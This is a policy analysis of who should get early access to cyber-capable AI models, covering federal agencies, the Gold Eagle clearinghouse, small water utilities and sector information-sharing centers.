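The experience of CISA, the federal agency that helps protect civilian networks and infrastructure, supports them. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, reported on June 17 that the agency had received full access about a week earlier. That was two months after Glasswing's launch partners started.

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt also think that private developers know too little about the threats to choose well on their own. The US government has classified intelligence and knows more about which systems its agencies and essential services depend on, so Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want it to run programs alongside the companies' own, with more attention to repair. Finding flaws faster can help attackers if a hospital can't install the fixes, so hospitals and similar operators may need other protection.

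Access has widened since these programs began. In June, Anthropic expanded Glasswing to include operators in power, water and health care. On September 3, OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support, giving priority to utilities, local governments, small banks, open-source maintainers and others with few resources. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) announced cheaper AI for all levels of US government and more help for their cyber defenders.

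These steps answer much of the complaint about who gets access. It is too early to say the same about repair, because OpenAI's $1 billion is the amount it plans to provide and doesn't show how many systems defenders fix with it.

An open-weight developer may be able to do better on cost. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, which puts constant scanning beyond many operators' budgets. If a new open-weight model is cheap enough to run, a security vendor could use the period before public release to test a low-cost scanning service and start offering it when the weights come out.

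Software makers should come first when the goal is to repair code that many organizations share. But a list of only software makers and security vendors would miss much of the custom government software and hard-to-patch industrial equipment, so the developer should keep some places for the organizations responsible for them.

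## Federal agencies as recipients and as selectors

The US government owns a lot of software that only it can repair, so some federal agencies have a good claim to early access. Under Executive Order 14409, agencies may also help choose the other recipients. The evidence on both roles comes mainly from Mythos and GPT-5.6, closed models whose developers could revoke users' access, so it applies to an open-weight release only by analogy.

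### What each agency would do with the model

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tests models and doesn't defend networks. In May 2026 it expanded its voluntary agreements to test models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). A developer could use its results to judge whether a model is ahead of what attackers already have, and so whether an early-access window is worth holding. CAISI therefore needs the model before the window opens. It should also test a version with the refusals removed, because attackers will have one soon after publication.

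CISA helps protect civilian federal networks and privately run infrastructure. It can order civilian agencies to fix flaws but can only advise most companies. The NSA protects military and intelligence systems and also spies on foreign ones.

Under an Energy Department program called CyTRICS, Idaho National Laboratory and several of the department's other laboratories test the devices that run power systems, often with the makers' cooperation. They have the physical equipment, so they can check whether a flaw reported by a model would open a circuit breaker. In a 2007 test at Idaho, researchers wrecked a large diesel generator by sending commands that opened and closed its breakers at the wrong moments.

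| Agency | Work with early access | Form of access that would usually do |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Measuring the model's abilities, with and without refusals | Hosted use and hosted fine-tuning, before the window |
| CISA | Searching civilian agencies' code, warning infrastructure operators | Hosted use for a named team, plus other recipients' findings |
| NSA | Testing military and intelligence networks | A secure facility or a sealed machine |
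| Energy laboratories | Testing industrial equipment and working with its makers on fixes | Hosted use from a connected laboratory |

The case for giving an agency access is clearest for software built for the government, which CISA has already begun searching with Mythos. *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the agency was searching government code repositories for flaws that spies or criminals could use. CPO Magazine identified the users as CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team, which also tests other agencies' defenses by trying to break in. Anonymous sources said the team had found a "large number" of flaws, which suggests the search is worthwhile. But they did not say how many had been fixed, and an agency may have to hire the contractor that wrote a program before it can fix anything.

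### Who had Mythos, and when

The NSA was an early user of Mythos Preview. Axios reported on April 19, 2026, that the agency had access even though the Defense Department, which oversees it, had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk." The label followed a contract dispute. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, and the company refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons.

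CISA had no access at that point, though Anthropic had briefed the agency on what Mythos could do and CAISI was reportedly testing the model. Axios reported that it was unclear whether turmoil at CISA had kept the agency from getting access sooner. CISA did not get full access until around June 10.

A 30-day window would have closed before CISA got access to the model, and access didn't settle what CISA should do with it. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that technology leaders at several agencies said that same week they had no clear direction on how to obtain or use Mythos. Officials were still considering whether CISA should use it to scan other agencies' networks (Kelley, 2026, *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*). DiMolfetta found that CISA was still waiting for guidance a week after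 it got access.

The NSA then lost some of its access because the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic. Some NSA analysts learned on June 19 that they would lose Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The agency may have kept earlier versions. About a week later, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reported that Anthropic was restoring access for selected organizations. By July 1 the Commerce Department had agreed to lift the controls (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*).

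An agency could cite this interruption as a reason to hold its own copy of the weights. The argument is weaker for an open-weight model, since the agency can download the weights on release day and would wait a few weeks at most.

The NSA used Mythos for red-teaming, according to a US official cited by The Economist's defense editor. In red-teaming, authorized testers attack a network so that its owner can fix the weaknesses, which is the kind of defensive work that early access is meant to support. Senator Mark Warner had earlier said the agency's director told him that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. That claim was widely repeated but probably wrong, since the official said Warner had misunderstood.

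### CISA's capacity to use what it gets

CISA had about 3,300 employees in January 2025 and 2,389 at the latest report, according to MeriTalk, a drop of about 28%. Many news reports put the drop slightly higher, at a third. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that CISA had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. An industry source told Axios that companies were no longer sure whom at the agency to share threat intelligence with.

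The administration has sent mixed signals about rebuilding CISA's workforce. Its budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would cut nearly 900 more positions and over $700 million (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). But Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said the agency needed about 600 new employees, according to The Record. By September, roughly 250 people had tentative job offers (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). If all of them joined and nobody else left, CISA would still be about 20% smaller than in January 2025.

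CISA's headcount is only a rough guide, because the team using Mythos may be small and well staffed. Even before the cuts, some experts doubted that CISA was protecting infrastructure effectively. The larger concern is that a few people with a strong model can find more flaws than a shrunken agency can explain to hundreds of system owners. Before granting access, a developer should ask CISA which code it will search, who will confirm the results and which officials can order repairs.

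### The NSA's two jobs

A flaw in widely used software is useful to both sides of the NSA. If the agency tells the maker, US users can protect themselves, but the NSA may lose a way into a foreign network. The government weighs these interests through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017:

1. An agency that learns of a new flaw, unknown to the public, submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it.
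2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one working day. They have five working days to agree or object.
3. If an agency objects, specialists have another seven working days to discuss the flaw and present options to a review board. The board includes the CIA and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Treasury and Commerce. An agency that disagrees with its decision can appeal.
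4. If the board decides on disclosure, the maker should hear within seven working days where possible. If it keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders every year.

The board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence. This process can be too slow for an early-access window. If each step takes its full time, a disputed flaw needs 20 working days, or four weeks, plus any wait for the board, which normally meets monthly, so the product's maker might not learn of the flaw until a 30-day window had closed.

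Critics of giving the NSA early access can point to EternalBlue, an attack tool the agency built around a Windows flaw and reportedly used for years. The NSA warned Microsoft only after losing control of the tool, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April. In May, the WannaCry attack used it to spread through unpatched computers, including many in British hospitals. An agency with an unreleased model could likewise stockpile flaws during the weeks meant for fixing them, and then lose control of the stockpile.

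The reply is that an agency studying foreign hackers can see what they are trying to break into, so it knows which weaknesses matter most and can tell the software's maker what to fix first. The NSA does sometimes disclose valuable flaws. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about one that let attackers disguise malicious software as coming from a trusted source, and Microsoft publicly credited the agency.

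Outsiders can't tell how typical that is. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it didn't say whether it had used them first. The intelligence agencies later reported disclosing 39 flaws in fiscal 2023 and gave no figure for those they kept.

An open-weight model's planned release date should make it easier for agencies to justify disclosing the flaws they find with it. Once the weights are public, anyone will be able to search for flaws that only the new model can find. Such a flaw then loses intelligence value and becomes more dangerous to US users. Under the review board's criteria, agencies should disclose nearly all of these flaws. The main exception is a flaw used in an attack that needs only a few days, because an agency could carry out the attack and then disclose the flaw.

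Leaving the NSA off the list of early recipients would delay its access only until the weights are published. For a closed model covered by the executive order, the agency may get access before any trusted partner does. The unpublished framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, however, so their developers can decide whether to give the agency early access.

A developer could reasonably let the NSA use the model on a sealed machine to test the agency's own networks, on condition that the agency promptly reports any flaw it finds in commercial or open-source software to the maker. Such a condition has some basis in the 2017 rules, which recognize that agreements with private partners can limit what the government does with a flaw. But the developer couldn't verify compliance, because the logs would be classified. A developer that finds this unacceptable can give access to CISA and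 the energy laboratories and make the NSA wait. Some defensive work on military systems would then be lost, though the NSA may already be doing much of it with closed models.

### Gold Eagle

The executive order created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, the order directed the treasury secretary to form it in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA.

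Treasury manages Gold Eagle, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. But when it launched on July 14, 2026, officials had not said which agency would run it day to day or how they would protect sensitive data (SC Media, 2026, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*). A White House official told reporters that the project would use closed models, including Mythos, to search for flaws.

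Reports come in through an online platform. CyberScoop described it as new and built with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, while GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* said Gold Eagle works within VINCE, an existing CISA system. Both accounts give the platform the same full name, so the new platform is probably an addition to VINCE. In August, CISA and Treasury launched a tool to spot duplicate reports and help confirm real flaws (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). The tool could spare maintainers from hearing about the same flaw from dozens of recipients.

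There is little evidence of Gold Eagle's results. The White House (2026) said the project had begun receiving flaws and setting priorities, but did not say how many flaws had been received, confirmed or fixed. Gold Eagle can't order companies to fix flaws. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said that the government's promises were overblown but that the project could help organizations decide what to patch first.

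Gold Eagle also doesn't give defenders a model to use. In *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, Ondrejka (2026) argues that the project has not solved the access problem, because US defenders must still follow authorization and procurement rules that attackers ignore. Ondrejka is chief technology officer of Onebrief, which sells planning software to military commands, and he acknowledges a commercial interest. His point about access still holds, because collecting reports doesn't let a hospital's security contractor use the model.

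A developer could let recipients send their findings to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, but recipients should report each flaw to its maker first or at the same time. The maker can then start on a fix even if the clearinghouse is slow. Telling the maker also makes it harder for an agency to keep the flaw secret, which matters because the NSA helped set up the clearinghouse. Until the government explains how it protects the data, recipients should hold back working attack code unless someone needs it to confirm the flaw.

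### The GPT-5.6 partner list

The clearest case of government involvement in choosing recipients is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI first gave a limited release in June 2026 at the government's request. OpenAI did not publicly name the partners whose details it had shared with officials, according to Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*.

It is unclear how much of the selection officials did. They may have received a finished list, struck names from OpenAI's draft or added their own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." His remark and the anonymous accounts given to CNBC suggest that officials had real influence. The White House denied approving releases, and no one has published the list or the reasons for it.

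OpenAI accepted the arrangement as the quickest route to a wider release, which it expected within weeks. It also said this level of government control shouldn't become permanent, because it would keep the model from developers, businesses, security professionals and foreign partners who could benefit. OpenAI had customers waiting, so its objection was partly commercial. But security professionals who were left out also lost time to work on defenses. Outsiders can't judge whether the selected partners used that time better, because they don't know who those partners were.

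### How much say to give the government

The best reason to involve officials is that they know things a developer can't find out. US intelligence agencies may know that hackers are targeting a little-known maker of pump controllers, or that a foreign service has an agent inside a candidate company. For years, Microsoft shared undisclosed flaws with firms linked to a Chinese intelligence ministry's database, and a warning from counterintelligence officials might have led it to change its list of recipients sooner.

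Even with good information, the government can choose badly. In 2026 it labeled a supplier a security risk while the NSA relied on that supplier's model, and then its export controls cut off some NSA analysts from the model. Politics may also affect which defenders get support. A person familiar with President Trump's thinking told Axios that Trump associates CISA with its former director's statement that the 2020 election was secure. That is one anonymous account, but the cuts to CISA are well documented.

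Officials also have a conflict of interest that a private developer doesn't. If an intelligence agency depends on a flaw in a company's product, it has a reason to keep that company off the list of recipients. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but a secret selection process would make it almost impossible to detect.

Five Democratic senators asked the administration on August 3 to publish its framework for reviewing models. They asked which agencies decide whether a model is a security risk, whether independent experts take part, and how a developer can appeal, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. A defender denied the weights needs an appeal as much as a developer does, because a firm that isn't told why it was refused can't correct a mistake.

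An open-weight developer should ask agencies to nominate candidates and raise objections, but make the final choice itself. Objections need more scrutiny than nominations, because a mistaken objection may leave millions of people waiting for a fix, while a mistaken nomination adds one recipient, whom the developer can vet like any other. Officials should therefore give at least an outline of the reason for an objection, even if the evidence is classified. If they refuse and the candidate is a major software maker, the developer can still offer it closely monitored hosted access, unless the developer has its own grounds for concern.

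## Infrastructure operators and the limits of small ones

Early access is largely meant to benefit people who depend on power, water, hospitals and banks. The organizations that run those services differ widely in what they could do with a new model in a few weeks, and some of the smallest could do almost nothing. Most of the evidence comes from hosted closed models and from security training that didn't involve AI, so it applies to an open-weight release only by analogy.

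### Large and small operators

JPMorganChase was one of Project Glasswing's first partners. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told shareholders in 2019 that the bank spent nearly $600 million a year on cybersecurity and had more than 3,000 employees working on it. A bank of that size can assign a team to a new model the day it arrives.

Most water utilities have no such team. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* cites 2025 figures from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) showing that the United States has about 156,000 public water systems, more than 97% of which serve fewer than 10,000 customers. Some people who took the institute's training said they were their utility's "only employee". In a 2021 survey by the Water Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body, well over a third of utilities said they spent less than 1% of their budget on securing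 office computers. Only about 30% had listed every device on the networks that control their pumps and valves.

Large operators can be slow to install fixes too. Federal reliability rules in force since 2016 give operators of the main US power grid 35 days to assess a new security patch, then another 35 to install it or write a plan for reducing the risk. A grid company could follow those rules and still be exposed when a 30-day window closed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites 2025 government figures showing that only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing updates within two weeks. Known flaws in industrial control equipment can go unpatched for years, according to *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026).

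Rural hospitals and community banks are often short of security staff too, but they depend on different suppliers. A community bank usually rents its main banking software from a company that maintains it for many banks and can install many of the fixes. A rural hospital relies on the makers of its scanners, monitors and records system. A water utility usually owns its control equipment and must maintain it for decades.

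### Why organizations that lag gain less from AI

Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge" for organizations that run old software, understaff security and install fixes late. They argue that the usual debate about whether AI favors attackers or defenders hardly applies to these organizations, because people in that debate assume that defenders spend more as the threat grows.

In a 2019 model by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, extra investment helps the attacker when both sides invest little, because the attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. When both invest heavily, it helps the defender, because a fixed piece of software has a finite number of flaws and a determined defender can find nearly all of them. An organization that doesn't increase its spending never reaches the level at which extra investment favors the defender.

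Many small infrastructure operators have escaped serious attacks so far. Murphy and Stone think this is because skilled attackers are scarce, most small targets aren't worth their time, and some fear arrest. AI weakens these protections by automating more of each attack, helping less skilled people and making attacks harder to trace. It also shortens the time between a published fix and a working attack. One of the two authors used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, public descriptions of several serious flaws and the programs' code history to exploit those flaws within hours.

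AI also helps defenders, but organizations that lag in security are slow to benefit. Writing fixes faster does little for an organization that is months behind on installing them. Tools that list an organization's devices or monitor its network for intruders could help more, but someone has to adapt them to each organization's systems.

The main example is the credit-reporting company Equifax. In March 2017 it learned of a critical flaw in software it used. Within days its staff patched the systems they knew about, but they missed one old web application. Attackers got in through it in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax shut it down on July 30. Years earlier, an audit had recommended that the company keep an accurate list of its systems. An AI tool could have drawn up that list, but so could ordinary software that Equifax had failed to install.

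Equifax was a large company with a security executive, so money alone doesn't prevent such failures. Murphy and Stone rely on cases and surveys and don't measure how much AI raises the number of attacks on weak organizations. Later events fit their prediction only loosely. In August 2026 the American Water Works Association relayed an FBI report that attackers had recently targeted utilities in at least seven states. US officials had warned a month earlier of possible attacks by groups linked to Iran, so politics may explain the attacks better than easier hacking does.

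### Thirty days at a small water utility

A hypothetical utility serves 6,000 people. It has five employees, one of whom looks after the computers alongside other duties, and an outside technician comes one day a week. Small industrial computers called controllers run the pumps and valves. On day 1, a developer offers the utility hosted access to a model whose weights the developer will publish at the end of day 30.

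| Days | Task | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | Getting approval | The manager needs the board's consent to upload plant data, and the board meets once a month |
| 10–12 | Opening an account | The developer checks the utility's identity and both sides sign terms |
| 13–18 | Listing the systems | An operator visits each well and pump station between other jobs |
| 19 | Running the model | A few hours of computing |
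| 19–26 | Judging the results | The technician needs two visits, a week apart |
| 27–30 | Making repairs | Staff change settings without interrupting the water supply |

The board has good reason to be careful. In 2026 an AI service provider asked for all of that year's control-system logs, and the EPA warned that such data is sensitive because it reveals how a utility operates. With hosted access, the utility at least does not need to find data-center chips. Three days to open an account is optimistic, since OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that applying for subsidized use guarantees neither access nor a timeline.

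On day 19 the model examines the utility's network diagrams, firewall settings and remote logins, along with copies of the controllers' software that the makers offer for download. It doesn't probe the controllers directly, because unexpected traffic can crash old controllers. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory avoided that danger by having Claude attack a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Anthropic says Claude took far less time than a human expert would have needed. A utility with five employees is unlikely to have such a simulation.

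Suppose the model reports 30 possible flaws. The technician spends half an hour on each, which fills most of two working days, and rejects eight as false alarms. Nine of the other 22 are faulty settings, such as a factory password or a remote login with no second check, and staff correct them by day 30. When the weights come out, 13 flaws remain:

- Six are in controllers whose maker hasn't written a fix.
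- Five have a fix, but installing it means stopping the plant, and the next planned shutdown is four months away.
- Two are in a computer too old to update, and the utility can't replace it until next year's budget.

The utility can block all traffic to the controllers except from the plant's own control screen, and it can practice running the pumps by hand. These steps reduce the danger but don't remove the flaws.

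The model runs for only a few hours of the 30 days. If the utility had gotten approval, opened the account and listed its systems beforehand, it could have corrected the settings by about day 12, but all 13 equipment flaws would still have been unfixed on day 30.

Even the nine corrected settings are a weak reason to give the utility an unreleased model, because a published model or a competent inspector would probably have found them. EPA inspections found critical vulnerabilities at 55% of 160 water utilities in one year, according to an undated article from AWWA.

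Real utilities might take longer than this one. The Cyber Readiness Institute designed its course on passwords, updates, phishing and file storage to take about six weeks, but most participants needed significantly more time.

### The August 2026 letter and its critics

In late August 2026, more than 100 technology, security and financial companies, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and CrowdStrike, signed OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more common within months and urged governments and AI companies to get capable models to defenders, starting with essential services.

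Security practitioners replied to the open letter within days in *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026), published by the security research and advisory firm IANS. Summer Craze Fowler said access to the best models wouldn't help operators whose staff don't know what to do with them. Models give varying answers, so someone has to build dependable controls around them, and she asked, "Who is building that at a local water company?" She wanted trained defenders, perhaps organized as an "AI Defense Corps", and subsidized help with using the tools. Wolfgang Goerlich pointed out that none of the letter's 116 signatories at that point was a hospital or a water utility. Josh More thought retiring old systems, dividing networks into separate parts and limiting users' privileges would do more good than another security technology.

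The critics are right about staff, but besides access, the letter's signatories called for funding, training and hands-on support through trusted security providers. Where operators can't patch a system without disrupting a service, the signatories recommended other protections and checks that those protections work. The better criticism is that no signatory committed any money in the letter, although OpenAI committed funding days later.

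### Four ways to help a small operator

| Remedy | What it provides | What the operator still has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidized use | Free or cheap use of a model | Run it, judge the results, make repairs | Needs staff the operator may not have |
| Shared security staff | An expert who serves several operators | Approve changes and schedule repairs | One person can visit only so many sites |
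| Managed service provider | Staff, tools and a model under contract | Give the provider access and approve changes | A break-in at the provider can reach many customers |
| Tested fixes | A repair or a temporary block from the equipment's maker | Install it | Doesn't correct the operator's own settings |

Subsidized use is the best-funded remedy. In September, OpenAI made a $1 billion commitment called Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, which it wants defenders to use within six months. It is also running a pilot with the states' sharing center. Separately, OpenAI offers Daybreak Blue at half price to every verified government body, and a publicly owned utility may qualify.

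Anthropic's earlier program for state, local and tribal governments is much smaller. It offers $15 million in credits, and smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 each, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*. The credits would cover 150 awards of $100,000.

Credits alone would save the hypothetical utility almost none of its 30 days, because running the model takes only a few hours. Training and technical support, which OpenAI's commitment also covers, could save more. After attacks on US water systems earlier in the year, OpenAI offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with access and technical help. It says teams reviewed code and settings, developed patches and confirmed fixes while the water systems kept running. That is encouraging, since having to stop the plant is often the obstacle to fixing flaws, but OpenAI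 did not say how many utilities were helped or how many flaws were fixed.

Shared staff would address the shortage more directly. The US Agriculture Department already funds "circuit riders", specialists who travel between rural water systems. A bill in Congress would add cybersecurity to their work, and in August 2026 AWWA was still urging lawmakers to pass it. A circuit rider could do the listing and judging that took the invented utility two weeks, and would also recognize the same faulty setting at the next site.

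The Cyber Readiness Institute's pilot for water utilities comes closest to a measured test of shared help. Over two years, it offered free training and coaches. Of the 113 utilities that expressed interest, 72 began the program and 43 finished. When the institute asked participants what might stop them from acting on the training, 26 cited a lack of security staff and 24 cited a lack of funding.

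The institute reports that 76.7% of the utilities with a coach finished, against 23.3% of those without. Those figures can't be completion rates, because 60 utilities had a coach and 76.7% of 60 is 46, more than the 43 that finished in total. The two percentages add up to 100 and match the shares of the 43 finishers with a coach (33) and without one (10). If that is what they measure, 55% of the coached utilities finished and 83% of the uncoached ones did. These rates don't show that coaching fails, since the 12 utilities that declined a coach may have been more capable from the start, but they remove the pilot's best evidence that coaching works. The institute also counted which utilities finished the course without testing whether their systems became harder to attack.

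Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, launched on October 8, 2026, centers on managed service providers. Anthropic is giving models, on-site engineers and threat research to 11 founding partners that operators already rely on. The partners include the security firms CrowdStrike and Dragos, the consultancies Accenture and Deloitte, and the equipment makers Hitachi and Rockwell Automation. They look for flaws in their customers' systems and fix them.

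Anthropic (2026) acknowledged the limits of model access, writing of Project Glasswing that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". *Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the company also called infrastructure hard to defend "in many ways that AI cannot fix". Its infrastructure program is starting with a small group of providers to learn what works, and Anthropic has not yet published results. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) reported that it was unclear who would pay for the computing or how partners would test fixes without disrupting utilities. Small utilities may not be able to afford these providers, so such a program could mostly help operators that already have contracts with them.

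Service providers are also attractive targets. Ransomware groups heavily targeted engineering firms, chemical suppliers and other companies that serve water utilities in early 2026, according to WaterISAC's *2026 Q1 Incident Report Summary* (2026). A provider that can change settings at 200 utilities needs much better security than any one of them.

Tested fixes require the least skill from the operator. In the example, if the controllers' maker had received the model on day 1, it might have finished fixes for the six unrepaired flaws before release. The plant would still have had to wait for its next shutdown to install some of them, so the maker should send a temporary measure with each fix, such as a firewall rule that blocks attacks on the flaw.

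However, makers can be slow to fix their products, or may no longer exist. Murphy and Stone describe how users of web servers quickly fixed Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in widely used encryption software. Users of industrial equipment that contained the same software had to wait weeks for its makers to rebuild and test their products, and never got a fix if the maker had gone out of business.

Small operators are probably best served when the maker supplies fixes and a provider or circuit rider installs them. The developer would then give hosted access to the maker and the provider, and send the utility only the findings that affect it.

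Some utilities may need simpler help. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, is running a 100-day project, ending on December 10, 2026, on small operators of essential services. The institute's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026) describes these operators as unlikely to deploy AI defenses. Its suggestions include disconnecting equipment that nobody can protect and holding a "Day Without Internet", when staff practice working by hand. Disconnecting the controllers would protect the invented utility from remote attacks on all 13 remaining flaws, including the two with no prospect of a patch, but staff would have to visit pump stations more often.

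### The case for direct access

Operators know things about their plants that no outsider can learn in a few weeks, such as which valve must never close while a pump is running, which alarm everyone ignores, and which temporary connection has been in place for 12 years. When a model finds a flaw in a controller, an operator can tell whether it could make the water unsafe or only distort a chart. Operators can also use this knowledge to ask the model better questions than a visiting consultant could.

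An excluded utility that receives only finished fixes also has to rely on its suppliers to judge which flaws matter, and it can't independently check that a fix works. It can't start learning to use the model until attackers have it too. Makers of industrial control equipment had a similar grievance in spring 2026. Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling 'annoyance' at exclusion from Anthropic's Mythos rollout* (2026) reported that they were pressing for access because Glasswing's first group had focused on technology and finance companies, although attackers often target the equipment they make.

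These arguments are strong for large operators. A grid company with its own security team can search its custom code and test fixes on spare equipment, and its knowledge isn't available anywhere else. Small operators have the same kind of knowledge but seldom have time to use it. In *AI Guardrails #4*, Bochman thinks only the best-resourced water utilities should consider experimenting with AI agents in or near their operations, and that the other 99% should wait and learn. Besides attackers, he worries about invented answers and models whose performance changes over time.

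Bochman's warning is about agents that work close to live equipment. A small utility could still safely ask a hosted model to sort a list of known flaws by urgency, which IANS recommends as a realistic first use. But it could do that with a model that is already public. Admitting every small utility would also greatly increase the risk of a leak.

A small operator should therefore get direct access only if it has already listed its systems, named the person who will do the work and found a problem that published models can't solve. A utility that meets those conditions shouldn't lose its place because it is small. A developer can still get much of the benefit of other small operators' local knowledge by paying them to work for a few days with the system maker or service provider that has the model. The operator can point out which failures would endanger people, so that the maker or provider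 can search for the flaws that would cause them.

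## Sector sharing centers and the proposed AI-ISAC

A developer can't vet and train thousands of small operators in a few weeks, so it may look for an organization that already knows them, which in many sectors is the information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). No ISAC has publicly reported taking part in an early release of model weights, so the evidence comes from the centers' ordinary work and from programs that use hosted closed models. This evidence applies to an open-weight release only by analogy.

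### How an ISAC works

Most ISACs are private nonprofits. Members usually pay yearly dues that rise with their size and send the center reports of attacks, suspicious emails and flaws. The center's analysts check the reports, compare them with other sources and send alerts to the other members, often without naming the victim. Denise Anderson, who heads the health sector's center, called ISACs "communities of trust" in Health-ISAC's *ISAC chief on CISA security rollbacks*. She noted that the financial center opened in 1999, before the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) existed.

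Each alert carries a label from a scheme called the Traffic Light Protocol, which tells recipients how far they may pass it on:

- Red is for the people who receive it directly and nobody else.
- Amber is for the recipient's organization and its clients, if they need to know. A stricter version leaves out the clients.
- Green is for the wider community of defenders, but not for public websites.
- Clear is for anyone.

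In September 2025, for example, Health-ISAC (2025) offered its members seven papers on AI from the financial sector's sharing center. It marked the notice "white," the old name for "clear," which allowed the American Hospital Association to post the notice on its website.

The labels work only if people obey them, since nothing stops a member from forwarding an amber alert. They can also hinder repairs. A small utility whose only computer expert is an outside technician may need the sender's permission before showing him an amber alert, because he is its supplier, not its client.

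Companies also share threat information because the law protects them when they do. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, regulators can't use the information against the company that supplied it, and the public can't obtain it through freedom-of-information requests. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, credits the law with helping ISACs grow. But Congress has recently renewed the law for only months at a time, and it was close to expiring again in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

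Uncertainty about legal protection has already reduced sharing with the government. In March 2025 DHS abolished a council where infrastructure companies could discuss risks privately with officials, and the oil and gas sector cut back what it shared, according to FDD (2026), another think tank. DHS has since created a replacement without the liability protections companies wanted (Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*). A developer that wants members to report flaws through a center should check which protections will apply during the early-access window.

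### Three centers compared

| Center | Members | Staff | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| FS-ISAC (finance) | About 5,000 firms in more than 70 countries | Analysts in several countries | Dues that rise with a firm's size |
| MS-ISAC (state and local government) | Thousands of public bodies, including utilities, hospitals, schools and police | A security operations center open around the clock | Largely federal until 2025, now mainly dues |
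| WaterISAC (water) | A few hundred utilities | A small team | Dues based on the population a utility serves |

FS-ISAC has the richest members and the steadiest income. WaterISAC reaches well under 1% of the country's public water systems, although its members include many of the largest.

MS-ISAC has changed the most. It belongs to a nonprofit, the Center for Internet Security, and had about 18,000 members when federal money let local governments join for free. CISA ended the funding agreement in 2025 and offered grants, free tools and direct help instead, according to StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026). The nonprofit then began charging dues. Senator Mark Warner has proposed restoring federal support at $50 million a year, about twice the earlier amount.

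The cut affected governments that had few alternatives. StateScoop cites a 2024 survey of local governments in which 80% of respondents had fewer than five dedicated security employees. A developer that relied on MS-ISAC to find local defenders would miss any town that left when the dues began, and those towns are probably among the poorest.

During an early-access window, a sharing center could nominate recipients, run the model for its members, or pass on the flaws and fixes that other recipients find.

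### Nominating recipients

Nominating defenders requires the least of a center. The center needs no chips and never handles the model, but it does need to know which organizations and products its sector depends on.

Four Comcast employees argue for outside nominations in a paper for Aspen Digital, a program of the Aspen Institute. They say no single developer can see which technologies every sector uses, so a developer choosing alone will leave gaps. They want published eligibility rules and want recipients to share what they learn through existing channels. One of them, Elizabeth Chernow, said at a June 2026 panel in Washington that a company "sitting in its own corner of the economy" couldn't fully understand how the sectors depend on each other (Congressional Internet Caucus Academy's *AI Cybersecurity After the Executive Order* (2026)).

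Comcast would be a candidate under the plan its employees proposed. They suggest sector councils and government bodies as conveners, with ISACs serving mainly as channels for findings. Their point about knowledge still applies to ISACs, since analysts at a water-sector center probably know which brand of controller most of its members use, and an AI developer probably doesn't.

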